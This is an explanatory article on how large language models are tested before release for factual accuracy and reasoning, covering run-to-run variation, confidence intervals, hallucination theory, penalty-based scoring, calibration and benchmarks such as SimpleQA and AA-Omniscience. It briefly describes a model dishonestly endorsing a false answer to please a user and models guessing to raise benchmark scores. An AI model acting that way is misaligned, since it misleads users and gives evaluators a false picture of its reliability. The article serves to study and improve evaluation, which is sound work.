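# How large language models are tested for factual accuracy and reasoning before release

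## What is being validated, and why it is hard

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, which it learns to do from enormous amounts of existing writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do coding assistants and AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Before releasing a new model, its developer validates it, which means gathering evidence about whether its statements are true and whether it can reason well enough for the work people will give it. Much of that evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method.

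A benchmark result usually appears as a single percentage, but that number is less certain than it looks, partly because of how language models produce answers.

### How a model produces an answer

A model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, because its replies are usually partly random. It builds a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. Each token's probability depends on all the earlier tokens, so a different word in the first sentence can lead to a different conclusion in the last. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable one.

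Temperature 0 ought to remove this variation, but in practice some remains. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) reports that one model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". This happened because servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference is enough to change which one is chosen. With software that kept the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 responses were identical, but generation was slower.

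How much a score varies between runs depends on the test. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic-centred models, reports three runs of each benchmark. Almost 90% of results varied by less than one point, but on one test of only 100 questions the standard deviation between runs reached 4.2 points. Programming work can be much less stable. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI agents that build websites, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail from one run to another at temperature 0.

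Consistent answers can still be wrong. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) repeatedly tested models on exam questions about Scrum, a project management method. Scores were nearly the same from run to run, yet a model could still misread the same restrictive wording every time.

### Validation, evaluation and testing

People in the field often use "evaluation", "testing", "verification" and "validation" interchangeably. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates them. Evaluation is the broad term for finding out whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. Testing is one way to do that, using a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. Verification means checking whether a system matches the specification its builders worked from,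 and validation means checking whether it meets the requirements of its intended use. A model's 90% on a medical exam is thus a test result, which becomes part of a validation only when someone can argue that the exam is relevant to the intended use, such as drafting discharge letters for a hospital. These definitions are provisional, since NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) invited comments on them until October 2026.

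The phrase "model validation" is older than language models. In statistics it means checking whether a chosen model suits the data, for instance by fitting it to one part of the data and seeing how well it predicts the rest. Banks validate the models they use to estimate losses and other risks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers that practice but excludes generative AI. A bank that predicts how many loans will fail can check the prediction later by counting the failures, but there is no comparable count for checking an essay or a piece of advice from a language model.

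Ordinary software testing methods are hard to apply to large language models. A programmer can usually specify the correct output for a given input, test each small part of a program separately, and then test the parts together. A large language model does not divide into parts that engineers can check one by one. According to NIST, formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, is also not generally achievable for large models. Evaluators can therefore establish only how a model is likely to behave.

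There is a further difficulty, which seems to me the deeper one for general-purpose models.

Validating a model requires knowing how it will be used. The developer knows the model in detail but seldom sees what resellers and customers will do with it, and the customers who know their own needs lack insight into the model. Before release, the developer can only test the model on tasks that stand in for the uses it expects, so the results are useful only to the extent that those tasks represent actual use.

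### Factual accuracy and task-relevant reasoning

Factual accuracy is the degree to which a model's statements agree with the world or with a document it was given. The two standards call for different tests. In a closed-book test, the model answers from what it learned in training, without search or documents. In a grounded test, it answers from supplied or retrieved documents, and the answer must agree with them. If a company's handbook lists an outdated holiday allowance, an assistant that repeats the figure passes the grounded test even though the figure is wrong. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, and it can occur in either setting.

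Task-relevant reasoning means drawing the right conclusions in the kind of work the model will do, such as working out which deadline in a contract applies or tracing a software fault to its cause. A model can get the facts right and the reasoning wrong, or the reverse. For example, two models might be asked whether Rome or New York is farther north. One replies, "Rome, because it is the older city." Both statements are true, but a city's age doesn't determine its latitude. The other replies, "New York, because it lies at 43 degrees north and Rome at 42." The reasoning is valid, but the answer is wrong because New York lies at about 41 degrees. A test that marks only the final answer would pass the first reply and fail the second.

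Accuracy also differs from honesty, which depends on whether a statement matches what the model itself represents as true rather than whether it matches the world. A model that repeats a popular myth from its training data is inaccurate but not dishonest. A model may be dishonest if it answers a neutral question correctly and then endorses the opposite to please a user who disagrees. An ordinary accuracy test records both as wrong answers, so it cannot distinguish them.

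### Four kinds of output

The form of the answer largely determines how much judgment scoring takes.

| Format | Typical output | What decides the score | Judgment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | One letter | A match with the answer key | Almost none |
| Short answer | A name, date or number | Agreement with a reference answer, allowing for other wordings | A little |
| Long text | A summary, report or piece of advice | Checks of single claims, or a list of criteria | A great deal |
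| Completed task | Working code or an updated database | An inspection of the final result, often by a program | Little in scoring, much in designing the check |

The formats that are easiest to score tend to be the least like real use, since few people ask a chatbot to choose between A, B, C and D. Open-ended output, which is usually long text, can be good in many different forms, so it can't be scored against a single reference answer. Evaluators can break a reply into checkable claims or grade it against a rubric, a written list of criteria with points for each. The grader may be a person or another language model (a model grader), and in both cases the grader's errors affect the score.

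Automatic checks of completed tasks can be wrong, although they make the results look more objective and are often possible. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on recent programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site, and counted a solution as correct only if the site's automatic judge accepted it. The judge's hidden tests are not exhaustive, so a faulty program can pass. About 7.3% of runs failed for exceeding the time limit, a result that can differ between two submissions of identical code.

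An agent's work also varies from one attempt to the next. In *AgentLens* (2026), one coding agent attempted 32 test cases five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. The variation in its overall score came mostly from whether it finished the job, and less from the graders' opinions. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluators, excludes agent evaluations from its best-practice document because they raise extra questions, including how to set up the closed environment in which the agent works.

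### How precise is one score?

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. The score is 70%, but another 1,000 questions of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the standard error of the score is then

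√(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. Here that gives √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.45 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is about 2.8 points, so it runs from 67.2% to 72.8%. If evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value for the pool. Precision is expensive: halving the interval takes four times as many questions. With only 100 questions, the same 70% carries a margin of about 9 points either way.

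The standard error formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not. A reading test may ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will tend to miss several of them. Miller recalculated the standard error for DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping roughly tripled it, from 0.44 to 1.34.

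On small benchmarks, the standard error formula can understate uncertainty. It gives a model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly a standard error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true scores and found that, at 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that is more accurate for small samples and gives a range of about 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20. The tests closest to professional work are often small because expert labels are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 annotated contracts that cost an estimated $2 million.

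Running the same questions again helps less than one might expect. Its value depends on what the score is meant to describe. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on these exact questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Repetition can pin down the first as closely as anyone likes. For the second, the variance of the score is

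(B + W/R) / N,

where N is the number of questions, R the number of runs, B the variation in success rates between questions, and W the average variation between runs on the same question. More runs shrink only W. In the LeetCode experiment, Zhou and colleagues found that about 80% of problems had the same result on all five runs, so W was small. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval for the median model by only 14%. The same reduction in the 700-out-of-1,000 example would take the margin from 2.8 points to about 2.4. The gain would be larger at a higher temperature than the 0.3 they used, or on a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty.

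Lowering the temperature to get steadier scores changes the model's behaviour and can shift the average score, so Miller advises against it unless the lower temperature is what is being studied.

A confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for errors in the answer key, test questions that leaked into the training data, or a test that measures something other than the ability its name suggests. Agreed ways of dealing with these problems are recent. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

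Developers and outside researchers therefore use several kinds of evidence. Theoretical work examines why models guess and how scoring rules can encourage it. Short questions with known answers measure factual accuracy quickly and easily, while longer answers must be checked claim by claim. Mathematics and programming problems provide checkable evidence of reasoning, and researchers alter the questions to test whether the scores are trustworthy. For professional tasks, experts judge the work directly or write rubrics, and models extend the experts' judgment by grading far more answers than they could read. Real conversations provide evidence of what people ask and where models fail them. Developers report some of these results in a system card, the document published with a model.

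## What theory says about guessing and scoring

A model that never learned a fact often makes up an answer instead of replying that it does not know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

According to one theory, early training produces a model that will state some falsehoods, even if everything it learned from was true. Developers then compare models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses looks better than one that admits uncertainty.

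### Facts that appear only once

Training has two main stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text and produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding good answers.

The argument about pretraining grew out of an earlier result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which concerns facts that follow no rule, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday. A model can learn from examples how to tell which of two numbers is larger, but no rule determines what the stranger ate. If the training text never mentions the lunch, the model cannot tell the true account from the many plausible false ones.

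The Good-Turing estimate, a method of Alan Turing's, can be used to estimate how much a model has not seen. The chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of items so far that appeared exactly once. For example, if 10 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings were of species seen only once, the next sighting has about a 10% chance of being a new species.

Kalai and Vempala proved a lower bound on how often a calibrated base model hallucinates about arbitrary facts, meaning facts that can't be inferred from others. The share of its generated statements about such facts that are false is at least close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data. A model is calibrated if it produces pieces of information about as often as they occur in real text. New facts keep appearing in real text, so a calibrated model must reserve some probability for statements absent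 from its training data. The training data doesn't show which of these are true, so most of that probability goes to false ones.

### From writing text to judging it

Kalai and Vempala's proof left out prompts and the option of saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues added both. They also extended the argument to other kinds of error by comparing the task of writing a valid reply with the task of judging whether a given reply is valid, which they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the Is-It-Valid test items are valid texts, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in training, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones.

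Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The model can then fail in two ways, and both imply errors when it writes:

- It may give a false text a probability above the threshold. That text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with probability greater than 1/|E|, more than twice as much.
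- It may give valid texts probabilities below the threshold. Suppose such texts make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the test. A calibrated model also writes below-threshold texts about 30% of the time. Few of these can be valid, because each valid text there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all the rest are errors.

Together these give the lower bound

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

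where |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration: it is the gap between how often the model and the training text produce texts above the threshold.

A birthday that never appears in the training data shows how the bound works. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. A model with no information about the date gives each one a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold, so it labels them all errors. This is wrong for the true date, which makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%, and δ is zero. With two valid replies (the true date and "I don't know"), the error rate must be at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

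A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. If the training text always gives a date, δ for this model would be 1 and the bound would fall below zero, so the theorem allows such a model. It rules out only a model that makes no errors and also matches its training text.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound, which holds with at least 99% probability:

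error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears with an answer exactly once, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. In the paper's summary example, if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. With 100 million examples, the correction terms lower that bound to about 18%, less any miscalibration. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 90%, so the bound is useless.

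Some errors have causes other than the rarity of a fact. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, probably because models process tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before it answers, counted correctly. Models also repeat mistakes in their training data. Rarity is a weaker explanation for invented book and article references, since most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

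Experiments support the general relationship better than the exact formula. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) examined how one-off facts, miscalibration and hallucination vary together. They drew conclusions only about the qualitative pattern because the coefficients varied so much between models and datasets. According to *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, one form of the Kalai–Vempala bound becomes vacuous when the training corpus is large relative to the number of unseen statements. Another form avoids this by adding an assumption about how probabilities are distributed.

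### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a base model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, guessing birthdays at random would earn about three points on 1,000 questions.

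"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks, including reasoning exams graded right or wrong. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point scale, and "I don't know" may score lower than an answer rated fair despite factual errors.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

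| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison again in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their paper published in *Nature*, and also tried telling the models never to abstain. With that instruction, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini at 20.2%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. The share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, and most of the additional answers were wrong.

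This comparison shows that accuracy scores can favour the less reliable of two models, but not how much hallucination the tests have caused. The claim that the tests cause hallucination also assumes that developers choose data, training methods and models by their scores, which is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it.

### The penalty for a wrong answer

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

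p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering raises the expected score when p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) > 0. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence, p, exceeds the threshold, t.

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) The expected score is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, which is zero at 75% confidence. The same calculation covers other common scores:

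| Scoring rule | Penalty | Expected score | Answer if confidence exceeds | Expected score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 0 | p | 0% | 0.6 |
| Net score | 1 | 2p − 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| t = 0.75 | 3 | 4p − 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| t = 0.9 | 9 | 10p − 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

A net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones. AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge, uses this method. It discourages wild guesses but still rewards any guess that is more likely to be right than wrong, which would be far too lax for questions about drug doses. On OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini has a net score of −4 and o4-mini has −51, which reverses their ranking by accuracy. Both scores are below the 0 that a model would get by never answering.

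An equivalent method gives t points for abstaining and nothing for an error. At t = 0.75, "I don't know" earns three quarters of a point, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% confident. Kalai and colleagues call a question with stated scoring an "open rubric". They argue that stating the rule matters because the right penalty depends on the use, and a model cannot be expected to match a threshold it has not been given.

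### Measuring calibration

A model benefits from following such a rule only if its confidence helps predict whether it is right. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Evaluators can ask the model to state its confidence, or they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers.

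Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states one of three confidence levels each time (the numbers are invented):

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 0 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by the number of answers in each. For this table, it is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a correct answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. The Brier score for the whole table is 0.218, and as with ECE, lower is better.

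A model can get a good ECE even when its confidence is uninformative. Suppose another model gives the same answers but states 65% confidence every time. Since 65 of the 100 answers are correct, its ECE is zero. But its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust, because it is the same for every answer. Its Brier score is worse, at about 0.228.

The Brier score is also closely related to the penalty rule. Suppose a model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds t, with correct answers earning 1 point, wrong answers 0 and abstentions t. Its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is (1 + accuracy − Brier score)/2. The Brier score thus in effect combines the model's decisions to answer or abstain at every threshold.

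Neither measure replaces a count of false statements. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that stated 0% confidence in every answer would have no calibration error if all its answers were wrong, and the maximum error if they were all correct.

### Can hallucination be eliminated?

Some researchers argue that language models cannot avoid all errors. One reason they give is that some problems are too hard for any program to solve in practice. Theorists have also proved that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

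Kalai and colleagues reply that errors are inevitable only for base models. A program with a calculator and a database of answers could answer the questions these cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training also makes models less calibrated than the theorem assumes. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less so afterwards.

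The reply is sound, but the database program could not answer most of what people ask. A model can avoid false statements by answering fewer questions, so developers need to find out how many correct answers they would lose. Larger models are not necessarily better at avoiding false statements. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no ability in Māori can simply respond "I don't know" to a question in Māori, but a model with some ability has to estimate whether it can answer correctly.

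### Would new scoring change the models?

In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether their scoring would make a known remedy for hallucination look worthwhile. Four leading models from 2025 each answered SimpleQA questions twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors and accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer judging by accuracy alone would reject the remedy. With a stated penalty of 1, its score rose from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three models' scores also rose.

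The experiment supports penalizing wrong answers more clearly than it supports telling models about the penalty. When the researchers applied the same penalty without telling the models, the remedy raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. The remedy also appeared to help when the stated penalty was zero, but then the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Stating the rule had some effect, since all four models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, without the remedy, each scored less than it would have by always abstaining.

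In other tests, models responded less to stated penalties. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 models mathematics, medical and science questions with penalties from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time, whatever the penalty.

A model may abstain more often because of a prompt's wording, without following the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models from different stages of post-training. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With this line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it.

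Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that number with the threshold. On a scale where 1 is perfect rule-following and 0 is ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. They have 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the largest systems. It still shows that evaluators should vary the threshold and check which answers change, because a high abstention rate alone is weak evidence that a model is following the threshold.

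Changing the reward during training works much better than describing it in a prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues trained models with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and a fixed penalty for an error. On competition mathematics problems, results without a penalty and with a penalty of 10 were:

| Training penalty | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Correct, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
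| 0 | 11.4% | Near 0% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 was a milder compromise, with 6.25% wrong and 87.6% of all problems still correct. On logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made the model abstain on every one.

There is weaker evidence that a single model can adjust to any stated threshold, which is one hope behind open rubrics. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt, it responded only slightly and did worse than models trained for one penalty each. Similarly, Moon found that a 7-billion-parameter model did not consistently follow thresholds it had not seen in training. A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model, by estimating the probability that each answer is correct and withholding answers whose probability is below t. In Moon's test, this method beat the models' own abstentions at t = 0.5, but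 did worse at t = 0.75 when the estimates had been calibrated on a different set of questions.

All of this concerns what happens once a developer adopts a penalty, and it is not yet known whether new scoring on public leaderboards would lead developers to adopt one. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that follows one in a test may still guess in ordinary conversation.

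### Thresholds for long answers

A biography may contain dozens of claims, some much more certain than others. In their theory, Kalai and colleagues count such a reply as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they note that degrees of error would be more natural. The strict definition becomes impractical as the number of claims grows. If a biography makes 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With a confidence threshold of 75%, the model should refuse to write it, even though a reader might find it very useful.

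The alternative is to apply the threshold to each claim, so that the model leaves out what it is unsure of. Prompting alone did not achieve this in *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for biographies containing only information it was 100% confident about, and none was fully correct when checked against Wikipedia. After they trained the model on examples with the least certain claims removed, 23.6% of its biographies were fully correct.

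In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to mark each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to base the final answer on the reliable steps. On five tests of long answers, this raised the average score of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 65.6 to 70.6. Training the same model to either answer or abstain lowered its score to 30.2. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, which combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims. A refusal contains no supported claims, so it scores zero, as does a reply in which every claim is false.

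## Short factual questions with known answers

A question such as "In what year was this artist born?" has a single answer, so evaluators can ask thousands like it and count how often a model answers correctly, answers incorrectly or declines to answer. Most of these tests are closed-book, meaning the model cannot look anything up. They also measure how well a model recognizes questions it cannot answer.

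### How researchers build such a test

OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions, is a typical example. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked annotators to write questions with a single answer that would not change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" breaks this rule because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are correct. Annotators had to write "which city" or "which company" instead, and had to specify the season when asking about a television character's partner. Every question also had to be answerable by the end of 2023, so that models with more recent training data had no advantage.

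The annotator who wrote a question supplied a web page that supported the answer. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first answer. The researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched and the supporting pages came from at least two websites.

As a final check, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. The researchers read all 56 and found that 15 were right, 13 were the annotator's mistakes, and 28 resulted from problems with the questions. About 3% of the test's questions are therefore probably faulty. In one case, reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

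A language model does the grading by comparing each reply with the reference answer. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst:

| Grade | Rule | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it | "Wout Weghorst" |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" |
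| Not attempted | Neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two.

SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard. Annotators saw replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one reply was wrong. A score of 40% on SimpleQA therefore doesn't mean that a model gets 60% of everyday facts wrong. FACTS Parametric, one part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), is closer to ordinary use because its questions reflect topics that many users showed an interest in, but it also includes only questions that were challenging for models.

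### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

Lin, Hilton and Evans designed an earlier test, *TruthfulQA* (2021), to measure whether models repeat common misconceptions, which they may learn by imitating human writing. They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, covering 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. The best model at the time was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people.

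The largest models were generally the least truthful. One explanation is that larger models learn their training text better, including its falsehoods. Another is that the questions happened to exploit other weaknesses of large models.

The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA had a serious flaw, because its true answers looked different from its false ones. TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the questions. *Judging by the Cover*, an audit of the test, found that 25% of true answers opened with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of false ones. True answers also tended to be longer and more hedged.

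In response, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* introduced a version that offers one true and one false answer, matched where possible for length and format. It reports that the TruthfulQA team's early evaluations gave little sign of models exploiting such cues, though newer models might. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested on the new version, probably came close to the human score, which leaves little room to tell today's much stronger models apart.

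### SimpleQA's first results

When OpenAI released SimpleQA, even the best models got fewer than half of the questions right:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 |

The F-score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. This kind of average stays low if either percentage is low. GPT-4o has a slightly higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although it gave far more wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the higher net score, at −7.2 compared with −22.6 for GPT-4o. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that a model that scores below 50% can raise its F-score by guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure.

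The researchers also used SimpleQA to measure calibration. When they asked models to state their confidence, the models consistently overstated it. They also asked each question 100 times and looked at the most common answer. The more often a model repeated that answer, the more likely the answer was to be correct, and for o1-preview, how often it gave an answer roughly matched how often such answers were correct.

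### What SimpleQA Verified repaired

Checking each question separately did not prevent problems in the set as a whole. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that 119 of the questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. About a third of all answers were dates, and some reference answers were wrong. The researchers, who work at Google, cut the set to 1,000 questions and recorded how Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score changed along the way:

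| Step | Questions left | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Correct or remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
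| Keep the hardest 1,000 | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Accepting a range of values for numerical answers raised the same model's score on the same questions by 1.9 points. For a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, the reference answer is 8,282. The old grader marked 8,333 as incorrect, but the new answer key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Small counts still have to match exactly.

Under the new grading instructions, a reply that lists several possible answers counts as not attempted unless it settles on one of them, so a model can't earn credit by listing guesses.

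Repairing the question set may have introduced a new bias. When choosing among similar questions, the researchers preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. Average scores hardly changed, but GPT-4o's fell by 3.5 points and Claude Opus 4's by 4.0. The preference for questions GPT-4o had missed could explain part of its drop.

On the finished test, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.3% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2%, but Claude attempted far fewer. Gemini was correct on 55.9% of the questions it attempted, and Claude on 54.1%.

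### AA-Omniscience

Many SimpleQA questions are trivia, such as which drummer opened a taco restaurant in Norco, California. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) instead covers knowledge that people use at work, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a company that runs independent tests of AI models.

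An AI agent using GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed unsuitable ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The company published 10% of the questions and kept the rest private so that developers could not train on them.

The prompt tells the model that it is better to admit it does not know than to give a wrong answer, but does not state a penalty. The grading has a fourth category, partially correct, for answers that are accurate but not at the right level of detail, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8.

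Besides accuracy, Artificial Analysis reports the net score, on a scale from −100 to 100, and a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + abstentions)

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator. It is the share of questions answered incorrectly among those the model did not get right, so a rate of 60% does not mean that 60% of the model's answers are false. Two invented models, each given 100 questions, show the difference:

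| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong | 24 | 7 |
| Abstentions | 16 | 63 |
| Hallucination rate | 24/40 = 60% | 7/70 = 10% |
| Wrong, of those answered | 24/84 = 29% | 7/37 = 19% |
| Net score | 36 | 23 |

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Model A gives 30 more correct answers than B but also 17 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice as long as a wrong answer does less than about 1.8 times (30/17) as much harm as a correct answer does good. A is the better choice for a writer who wants leads and will check each one, but a pharmacy that answers questions about doses without a person checking would be better off with B.

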